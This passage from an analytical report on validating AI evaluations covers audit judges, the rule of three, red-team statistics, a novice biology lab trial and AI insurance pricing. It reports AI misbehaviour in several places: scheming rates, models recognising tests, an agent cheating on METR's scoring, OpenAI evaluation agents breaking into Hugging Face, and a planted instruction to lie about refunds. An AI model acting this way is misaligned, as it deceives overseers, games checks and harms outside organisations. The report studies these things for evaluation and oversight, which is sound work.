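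The auditor's instructions can also affect the results. Souly and colleagues originally told the auditor that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks look suspicious. For instance, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework, which models sometimes refused to help with. When the researchers removed that instruction and related wording, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the pre-release Opus 4.5, so no single correction could have adjusted both models' scores. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research, mentions a study that found a much larger effect, in which one change to the software around a model moved its measured rate of scheming from 0% to 59%.

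How often a target appears to mention being tested depends on how the attempts are counted. Suppose the target says it might be in a test on the first two attempts, the auditor goes back and tries again each time, and the target doesn't mention a test on the third. The target has mentioned a test if any attempt counts, but not if only the last one does, and its rate is 67% if the attempts are averaged. UK AISI reports all three measures. The last attempt is useful for judging how realistic the auditor can make a scenario, but it would be a misleading estimate of how often the target is suspicious.

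Changing the judge could alter a ranking because language-model graders often favour related models. Anthropic used two auditors and three judges from different companies for its Petri 2.0 comparison, which gave 1,086 scores per target. However, the published comparison averages these scores, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change with a different judge. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking from public conversations closely matched Petri's, which suggests that large differences between models still appear when the method changes. A customer comparing two models with similar scores should still check each judge's ranking separately.

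Missing scores need checking too. If the judge refuses to read a transcript, perhaps because it contains dangerous instructions, Petri keeps the transcript without a score. These transcripts may be among the worst, so a customer who ignores them could make a bad model look better.

An airline could also plant a fault itself. It could secretly instruct a copy of its agent to tell passengers that failed refunds had gone through, then run its audit on the altered copy and the normal one. If the audit caught the altered copy in 18 of 20 runs and wrongly flagged the normal one in two of 20, the airline would have a rough sensitivity and false-alarm rate for that fault when using its own scenarios and judge. If the audit caught the altered copy in only five runs, the airline would know to fix its scenarios or judge before using the audit on a new model. An agent following an instruction to lie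 is probably easier to catch than one that learned to lie in training, so the audit would probably catch subtler faults less often.

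## Tests for severe harms that have rarely or never occurred

Developers also test models for harms so severe that a single case could be a disaster, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Nobody can validate these tests against actual cases, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis score, because the harm may never have happened, researchers can't ethically produce it, and a developer that sees it coming will try to prevent it. Insurers had too few great hurricanes to check their models' estimates for the most severe storms, but they could still check the models against smaller ones.

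Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the safeguards worked, the tests overestimated the danger, or nobody tried.

For biological misuse, researchers can observe only part of the outcome, such as whether novices get further with harmless laboratory work when they have a language model. Unauthorised actions by AI agents are different, because agents have already broken into a system without permission.

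### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, a single test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

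Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in a medical journal in 1983. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the test results are compatible with up to about 30,000 failures.

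The 30,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but this model might never fail at all. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, then fail about 1,000 times in those 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need to run 30 million tests without a failure.

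### When the bound applies

The rule applies only when tests are independent of each other and representative of real use. In red-team evaluations, testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions from these evaluations, which it calls statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalisation.

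Statistical sufficiency means having enough independent tests. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The developer's 1,000 tests are then worth about 294, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. (This is only an approximation, as Kaur says.)

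Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of the prompts. This implies that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts can trigger a harmful response. The share of responses that are harmful matters more to users, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

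Distributional validity means that the tests resemble the requests the model will receive in use. If 1% of real requests are in a language the tests never covered, and the model fails on 10% of those, it will fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses. Tests in English would not reveal this, however many the model passed. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Some difference is expected, because most users aren't attackers and a test of misuse shouldn't look like ordinary chat. Testers need a large collection of real attacks, but Kaur knows of no public one.

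Structural generalisation is the hardest condition to check. A model may refuse a harmful request and then answer the same request in the past tense, in another language or as part of a role-play. Passing a test supports a general claim about safety only if the model also behaves safely when it faces reworded requests and new kinds of attack. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test also fails this condition.

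The rule of three also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches 80% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests is 3/800, or 0.375%. If it catches about 8%, as did a small grader that Im tested on airline conversations, the developer would have the same clean report but the upper bound would be 3.75%.

### How much a clean result should change a decision

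An upper bound doesn't tell a regulator how much more confident to be in a model than before. Kaur works this out by comparing two possibilities, that the model fails at some dangerous rate or at half that rate, which Kaur treats as acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds of the dangerous rate by

[(1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*

With 520 clean tests, and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, this comes to 0.77. A regulator who thought the two rates equally likely before the tests would now put the probability of the dangerous rate at about 44% instead of 50%. The table shows how many clean tests it takes to shift the odds further.

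| Reduction in the odds of the dangerous rate | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough for every entry in the first column but almost none in the others. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model fails at half the dangerous rate, which makes the task harder than necessary because two similar rates are difficult to tell apart. If an acceptable model were one that never failed, about half as many tests would be enough, but that reduction would help little when the harm is very rare.

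Which row a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the last row.

Skilled testers can learn much more from each attempt than from each prompt on a fixed list. If a team would break through a dangerous model's defences 90% of the time and an acceptable model's 10% of the time, its failure lowers the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But a high success rate for attacks doesn't make a test informative. If the team would also break through an acceptable model's defences 85% of the time, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.

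These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the 90%, testers need a model they know has the dangerous capability, much as an audit needs planted behaviours. They also have to count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, because each message is based on the last reply.

### A laboratory trial of what written tests imply

In most biology tests, the model answers written questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a widely used one, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and recent models scored 55% to 61%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of written and digital tasks, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate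 as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

A novice who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little or no lab experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without their usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

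Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was well within what chance could produce. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

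The trial is good evidence against the largest effects that the written tests seemed to suggest, but so few people in either group finished that it is only weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled analysis was done after the fact, so it is less secure than the planned comparison.

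An outsider would be wrong to correct written scores by the ratio between the two studies' figures (1.42 is about a third of 4.16). One figure measures accuracy on questions and the other measures completion of physical tasks, and the studies involved different people and models.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests miss hands-on skill, and that novices can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But a later analysis of the same trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND attributes more of the failure to the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at the cloning task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. According to the original coding, 56 people in the language-model group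 had asked for the right materials and only 12 succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

This matters for newer models because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. But better advice wouldn't necessarily have helped the other participants, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. SecureBio also has an interest in the question, because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and written tests look more relevant if bad advice held people back. Its staff have also argued, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge”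 Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak), that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore poor protection.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still cites Hong and colleagues' results for novices' laboratory work. One of the trial's authors explains the delay in a post for METR (2026). The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to validate the quicker written tests that developers run on each model between trials. This would work only for releases that a developer can reverse, because a company that learns of a danger six months later can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts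 but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

### Incidents involving AI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR published an independent investigation. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

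Earlier tests had shown broadly similar behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's June tests was a warning that a model might target the scoring instead of doing the task. But the rate of cheating in a test doesn't measure how likely agents are to attack another company's systems.

OpenAI compared predicted and observed misbehaviour among its internal coding agents during ordinary coding work, so the comparison can't show whether the company's tests would have predicted the breach. To check that, OpenAI would need a forecast from before the evaluation and the number of similar runs that ended without an incident, since one breach in 1,000 runs is a very different result from one in a million. It should also count the breach as a single event, even though many agents took part, because they were exchanging messages and didn't act independently.

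Even with such a count, an airline couldn't apply the rate to its customer service agent, because an evaluation of hacking skill gives agents a reason to attack something, which a request to change a booking does not. The breach disproves the claim that agents will stay inside a test environment, but it provides little evidence about how often they misbehave in normal work.

The UK AI Security Institute's later simulations with Astra can be repeated many times, but the model often considered that its targets might be simulated. Running agents on the live internet would remove some of that doubt but would expose real organisations to the harm the test is meant to prevent.

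### Substitutes for outcomes

A component test checks one thing that a harmful act would require. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI companies use, tests whether agents can do tasks that combine biology and software. Leading models match or exceed human experts on it. Its developers also had one model write instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA, so a physical experiment supports at least one of the written results.

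Component tests are most useful when the model fails them, because a model that can't do something the harm requires can't cause the harm alone. According to METR, companies could until recently use biology benchmarks this way, because models did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most of them, passing one more benchmark adds little information.

Passing a test of each step doesn't show that somebody could complete the whole sequence. If a job has three independent steps and novices complete each one half the time, one novice in eight will finish. Help that makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely raises this to about one in three, 2.7 times as many. But real steps aren't independent. People who are good at one are often good at the next, and a single very hard step can stop nearly everyone. Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of only 1.32 times for the three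 core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They also supplied the materials and the laboratory, which somebody working alone would have to obtain.

Agreement between independent tools is another substitute, but its value depends on how much the tools differ. AdvBench and HarmBench contain similar prompts, so Kaur regards them as partly redundant, and a clean result on both is weaker evidence than it seems. The OpenAI study and the RAND exercise that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites both found no statistically significant benefit from earlier language models, but neither involved laboratory work, so both could easily have missed the same risks. A written test and a laboratory trial differ enough for agreement between them to be informative, but in this case their results disagreed.

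Researchers can also ask experts for predictions, and the laboratory trial gave them a rare chance to check those predictions against results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 people predicted the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

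| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so this could partly be chance. The larger problem is that the decision depends on the risk of a real outbreak, and nobody can check forecasts of that risk in the same way. The median forecast gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and this fell to 0.2% after forecasters saw the trial's results. Those who had predicted the trial well gave only slightly lower figures, so accuracy on the trial does not help much in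 choosing whose outbreak forecast to believe.

The last substitute is a safety margin, which means taking precautions before the evidence shows that they are necessary. Suppose a developer has decided to strengthen its safeguards once models double a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' central estimate of 1.42 would not trigger this, but the upper end of their interval, 2.62, would. Acting on the upper end allows for the trial's uncertainty, but not for improvements in models since the trial. Insurers add similar margins, called loadings, to their premiums, but they can later compare some of these with claims.

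Margins also have to allow time to build safeguards. METR points out that safeguards against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months, so a company that starts only after a trial finds a danger will have none ready. Safeguards also block legitimate scientists, but using them early lets a developer find and reduce those false alarms, which is a good reason to start with a margin and then adjust it.

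### Whether a failure outweighs a clean record

A common argument is that a positive result, in which the test finds the danger, supports caution more strongly than a negative result supports release. A single dangerous output shows that the model can produce it, but if 1,000 attempts produce none, someone more skilled may still succeed. Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure with a 1% chance of being a false alarm raises the odds that the model has the capability 100-fold, while a clean result for a rare failure barely changes them.

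The argument is much weaker when the question is how often a model fails. Kaur calculates that with 520 tests and a dangerous rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Kaur's formula shows that this is not a case of good news outweighing bad. The table shows how each result changes the odds that the model fails at the dangerous rate rather than at half that rate.

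| Dangerous rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

In the first two rows, both results make the dangerous rate less likely. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure is fairly reassuring. One failure counts against the model, and a clean result counts more strongly in its favour, only when the dangerous rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer harms, the failure is the stronger evidence, as argued, but it can at most double the odds here because the two rates are so close.

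A positive result can also be wrong. When failures are rare, most of a grader's flags may be false alarms, as were all the sabotage flags that people reviewed for the UK AI Security Institute. A test scenario can also be so artificial that the model's behaviour in it is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. A failure should carry more weight than a clean result only after it has been reproduced and a person has reviewed it.

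Another objection is that blocking a release after any failure discourages careful testing. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably pass all of 500 tests but will almost certainly fail at least one of 30,000, so a careful developer would be blocked while a careless one goes ahead. A regulator could avoid this by setting the number and type of tests in advance and treating a small sample with no failures as missing evidence.

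Negative results should still count as some evidence. Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk after learning that the trial had found no significant effect, and nine raised it. Lowering the estimate seems reasonable, since the trial could have found a large effect and didn't.

Negative results go out of date faster than positive ones. If a mid-2025 model had greatly helped novices in the laboratory, a more capable model from 2026 probably would too, unless its safeguards stopped it. The finding that the older models gave no significant help is weaker evidence about newer ones, particularly when the newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held the novices back.

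## Insurers pricing cyber and AI risk with few claims

A regulator can ask for more tests when those for a rare harm are inconclusive, but an insurer asked for a quote has to name a price or decline the business. Actuaries have long had a formula for pricing from a short claims record, and it shows why new risks like cyber attacks and AI failures are hard to insure.

### Weighing a short record against an outside estimate

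The formula is called credibility weighting:

estimate = *Z* × own experience + (1 − *Z*) × outside estimate, with *Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

*n* is the number of years of claims the insurer has, and *k* is the number of years it would need before its own record should get as much weight as the outside estimate. If *k* is 50 and the insurer has ten years of data, the weight on its own record, *Z*, is 10/60, or about 0.17. If its claims averaged $2 million a year and a vendor's model estimates $6 million, the combined estimate is about $5.3 million.

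The value of *k* is the variance of a single year's losses divided by the expected squared error of the outside estimate, so it is large when losses vary a lot from year to year and small when the outside estimate is likely to be far off. An insurer that doubles its estimate of the vendor's typical error should divide *k* by four.

| Years of own data | Estimate with *k* = 50 | Estimate with *k* = 12.5 |
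|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| 10 | $5.3m | $4.2m |
| 50 | $4.0m | $2.8m |

With no data, *Z* is zero whatever the value of *k*. The vendor's figure therefore gets full weight when nobody has tested it, even if the insurer thinks it is poor. The formula isn't wrong, because there is no other estimate to average in. But it only divides the weight between two estimates, so the insurer can't use it to judge whether the result is good enough to sell a policy on.

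Ten years without a catastrophe may not help insurers much either, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, such a record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance of up to about 26%.

Insurers with few claims to price from mainly limit how much depends on their estimates. Lloyd's *Non-Natural Catastrophe Exposure Management* (2024) describes how the better-run insurers in its market handle risks such as cyber attacks and war. They calculate what specific scenarios would cost them, cap their exposure by country, industry or product, and have several experts challenge any judgement used in place of data. Some use a vendor's model only to check their own figures.

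A cap limits an insurer's losses without requiring it to estimate how likely they are. If an insurer pays at most $1 million per policy and covers no more than 200 companies that depend on one cloud provider, an outage at that provider can't cost it more than $200 million, however inaccurate its model is. The insurer still has to guess how often such an outage will happen to set the premium.

Exclusions and strict policy wordings can reduce insurers' losses further by leaving more of the loss with customers. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, estimated that the most stringent wordings could cut the 1-in-100-year loss for US cyber insurers by up to 65%, according to Insurance Insider US's *Stringent event wordings could reduce 1-in-100-year US cyber loss by 55%-65%*.

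### Three models of the same cyber market

Cyber insurance is further along than AI insurance. Cyber insurers have plenty of ordinary claims and several competing catastrophe models, but no catastrophe has happened yet. The models work like hurricane models, except that they simulate ransomware attacks or cloud outages instead of storms.

Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, ran three vendors' models on portfolios it had built to represent the world's cyber policies and adjusted the settings to make the results comparable. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) gives these losses:

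| | CyberCube | Guidewire Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 1-in-50-year loss | $24.9bn | $9.3bn | $6.7bn |
| Global, 1-in-200-year loss | $45.6bn | $24.1bn | $20.1bn |
| Asia-Pacific, 1-in-200-year loss | $8.9bn | $2.3bn | $5.1bn |

The whole market collected about $16.6 billion in premiums in 2024, so the 1-in-200-year loss would equal 1.2 to 2.8 years of premiums. Insurers can't reconcile the models by scaling one of them up or down, because Cyence's estimate is higher than Moody's globally but lower in Asia-Pacific. The estimates also differ more, in relative terms, for the events that insurers are more likely to see. The highest is 3.7 times the lowest for the 1-in-50-year loss, compared with 2.3 times for the 1-in-200-year loss.

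Guy Carpenter attributes much of the difference between the models to how many companies each vendor thinks one event would hit. The models agree most closely on data theft, which has many precedents, and least on cloud outages, which have few. We would expect this pattern if the gaps reflect missing data, and it suggests that the models' agreement on data theft is some evidence that their estimates are accurate.

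More disagreement among cyber models may still be healthier than a false consensus. But Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, regards it as a key reason cyber insurers struggle to buy enough reinsurance, according to Insurance Insider's *Divergence in cyber modelling behind cyber re capacity shortage*.

### What Gallagher Re found inside the models

Gallagher's *Evaluation of Cyber Models* (2022) distinguishes "validation", a deep check of whether a model's data and assumptions are correct, from "evaluation", the portfolio check that Lloyd's asked for in 2012. It describes validation as unachievable for most insurers but evaluation as manageable.

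Its analysts ran an example portfolio through five models, then changed one input at a time. They removed the companies' names, set every company's country to the United States, or marked every industry as unknown. The names matter because many of the models look up each company in a database to fill in details the insurer doesn't have. When a model can't find a match, it may substitute an invented company with similar characteristics.

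This makes some models unreliable in the sense used in the first section. Two almost identical portfolios can get different substitutes and so different modeled losses. Some models also use security scores from outside firms, which can change many times a year without notice, so the same portfolio can produce a different loss in June than in March.

Gallagher Re also reports plain errors in the models' financial calculations, which the vendors have since fixed. One model effectively ignored waiting periods, the hours of disruption before a policy starts to pay for lost business. If a retailer loses $50,000 an hour for ten hours and its policy doesn't cover the first eight, the insurer owes $100,000, but a model that ignores the waiting period would calculate $500,000. Other models counted the same revenue more than once, or calculated a full-limit payout for ransomware losses too small to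 trigger the policy.

An insurer can find errors like these without a single claim, by entering a simple policy and working out the answer by hand. The more important assumptions can't be checked this way. Vendors rely on experts to say how often a major attack will happen and how far it will spread, and an outside expert who disagrees is offering another opinion. Gallagher Re's advice is to examine how the vendor consulted its experts. This seems sensible, but a careful process can still produce a bad number. (Gallagher Re also has a commercial interest, since it helps clients with such evaluations.)

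Even a sound model may not fit a particular insurer. Guy Carpenter's *Evolution of cyber cat modelling* (2024) notes that specialist cyber insurers adjust vendors' results for the customers they choose and how secure those customers are. This matters most for small businesses, because the models don't reflect how much security differs between those that buy insurance and those that don't.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a test

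On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. The accident disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world at the same time, which is the kind of event cyber insurers fear.

Estimates of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage appeared within days. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) compares the firm's own estimate with those of two vendors. Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) adds an estimate from Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, and Reinsurance News reports one from Coalition, a cyber insurer.

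| Estimate from | Range | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $400m to $1.5bn | Insured losses |
| Guy Carpenter | $300m to $1bn | Insured losses |
| Parametrix | $540m to $1.08bn | Insured losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| Coalition | $270m or lower, up to $960m | Losses of US policyholders, before limits on their cover |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1bn to $3bn | Economic losses, insured or not |

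The highest figure is 11 times the lowest, but much of that gap comes from counting different things. The two estimates of all insured losses overlap a lot, but Guy Carpenter used vendors' tools to produce its estimate, so it isn't independent.

The two ranges reflect different uncertainties. Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion and assumed that insurers would pay 10% to 20% of them, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Its whole range therefore comes from uncertainty about insurance terms. Coalition's range comes mostly from uncertainty about how many systems were affected, and Coalition called its assumption about that number its least credible.

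The amount insurers eventually paid is harder to establish. Verisk's claims unit surveyed the market and expected at least $250 million, Carrier Management reported at the time. The head of Beazley, a leading cyber insurer, had expected a total in the low single-digit billions (Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*). But by 9 August his company had received only a small fraction of the notifications that followed less prominent incidents, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley rides CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications* (2024). A year after the outage, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that industry sources described the financial impact as negligible.

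No final count of the claims appears to be public. Losses described as "negligible" were probably not several billion dollars, but the word could describe either $300 million or $1 billion, since these are about 2% and 6% of a year's premiums. The public evidence shows at most that losses were lower than many insurers first feared, and possibly near the bottom of the published ranges.

Guy Carpenter attributes this largely to timing. About 90% of systems were working again within 12 hours, and waiting periods typically last 4 to 12 hours. A model with the waiting-period error that Gallagher Re found would have been badly wrong about this event.

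The outage tested only part of any model. Like a single hurricane landfall, it couldn't show whether the models overestimate or underestimate how often such events happen. Some vendors' models covered only malicious events, so they were already known to omit accidental outages. Guy Carpenter had to take the nearest scenarios, change the number of affected companies and the length of the outage, and keep only the business interruption costs, so the exercise tested the analysts' adjustments as well as the models.

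CyberCube suggested using the outage to check models against a counterfactual, such as ransomware causing the same spread of damage. This could expose an implausible assumption, but the "actual" loss in the comparison is itself an estimate.

Losses from one cyber incident may be a poor guide to losses from the next. Guy Carpenter's preliminary figures for the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, are $500 million in insured losses across about 2,620 organisations, or roughly $190,000 each. Its figures for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, are $50 million across about 63,000 organisations, or roughly $800 each. Vendors' ranges have not clearly become narrower either. CyberCube's loss estimate for the October 2025 failure of Amazon's cloud service was $38 million to $581 million, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD outages*.

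### Cover for AI failures

Insurers have even less data for pricing AI risk than cyber risk. Gallagher Re found that cyber, professional and general liability policies often don't address invented answers, discriminatory decisions or a model whose behaviour changes over time, as reported in Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. AI vendors often limit their liability by contract, so an airline whose AI agent promises passengers refunds they aren't due may have to pay for them itself.

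Some insurers are excluding AI risk rather than pricing it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording and builds catastrophe models, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that US insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

Others sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability policies through Lloyd's in 2025. Both assess the customer's system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes technical testing. Testudo, which can write policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, also provides AI-specific cover, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*.

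Insurers have no settled way to price these policies. The Royal Gazette reported that a Gallagher Re executive asked at an industry panel whether to look at past lawsuits, estimate the frequency and size of losses, or connect to a customer's AI system and stress-test it. Under the third approach, the evaluation score becomes the outside estimate in the credibility formula, with no claims to weigh it against.

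But someone still has to convert a score into an estimate of losses. Suppose an airline's AI agent will have a million conversations a year, and tests suggest that it fails in 2% of them. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a claim of $5,000, the insurer should expect to pay $100,000 a year. If one in 100 does, it should expect to pay $1 million. Better testing would improve only the 2% estimate, because no benchmark measures how many failures lead to claims.

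Gallagher Re reached a similar conclusion in a June 2026 report. It argued that current tests weren't designed for underwriting, so reinsurers add a loading for their uncertainty (Rosanes's *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (2026)). Mixides's *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (2026) adds that the tests tend to measure performance instead of how a system behaves in operation. Gallagher Re also asked how insurers can price the risk from advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that are closed to independent scrutiny (Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026)). As a broker, Gallagher Re earns more if insurers cover more AI, so it has a reason to want better tests, but its criticism fits the evidence from coding benchmarks and planted behaviours.

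Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI evaluation scores with later insurance claims, so outsiders can't check whether an insurer is right to give a discount for a good score or a certificate.

### Whether claims will supply the missing outcomes

Supporters of AI insurance hope it will fix this. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to record what went wrong and find out which tests would have predicted it. Experience with cyber insurance gives some support to this hope. US insurers report their cyber claims to regulators, and the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, shows about 4.4 million policies in 2024 and a rise of almost 40% in claims. In 2021, leading insurers formed CyberAcuView, which pools claims data from 40% to 50% of the US market, according to Insurance Insider's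 *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*.

The first obstacle is the small number of claims. Suppose 2% of policyholders with an AI certificate make a claim each year, compared with 4% of those without. An insurer would need about 1,140 policies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in one year. A large insurer could reach that number for common, small losses. It would also need to insure some customers who failed the test, because otherwise it couldn't learn whether they would have made more claims.

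Claims also arrive late. PERILS, which compiles industry losses, publishes the first estimate for its cyber loss index up to six months after an event and updates it for up to three years. An AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Late claims could still be useful, because the insurer mainly wants to know whether a type of test predicts claims, and that could hold across several versions. To find out, the insurer would need to have recorded which version each customer used and how it scored. Gallagher's *The risk of a cyber catastrophe* describes the coding of catastrophe claims in cyber insurance as inconsistent or non-existent.

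Confidentiality would be easier to overcome, but so far the cyber market has shared data mostly with insurers. CyberAcuView's members have to contribute data to receive any, and only subscribers can see the PERILS figures. Public totals like the NAIC's can't show whether companies with better security scores made fewer claims. Regulators could ask insurers to report AI claims by type of system and test result, without naming customers.

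Losses that hit many policies at once are the most serious problem. Gallagher Re warns that a fault in a widely used AI model could lead to claims in several industries at the same time (Reinsurance News). If 1,140 policyholders use the same model and the correlation between their losses is only 0.01, they count as about 92 independent policies under the correction for related tests in the previous section. An insurer with a thousand customers could have several good years and still learn little about the event that might bankrupt it.

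Claims data also include only losses that a policy covers. If Parametrix's estimates for the CrowdStrike outage are about right, 80% to 90% of the largest companies' direct losses were uninsured. Exclusions would make the gap larger for AI, and insurers are most likely to exclude the severe losses for which evidence is scarcest. Insurers could plausibly learn within a few years whether a test predicts wrong refunds and bad advice, but they will probably still rely on scenarios and caps for a failure that hits every customer of one model.

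## US bank guidance and AI audit laws on relying on a supplier's tool

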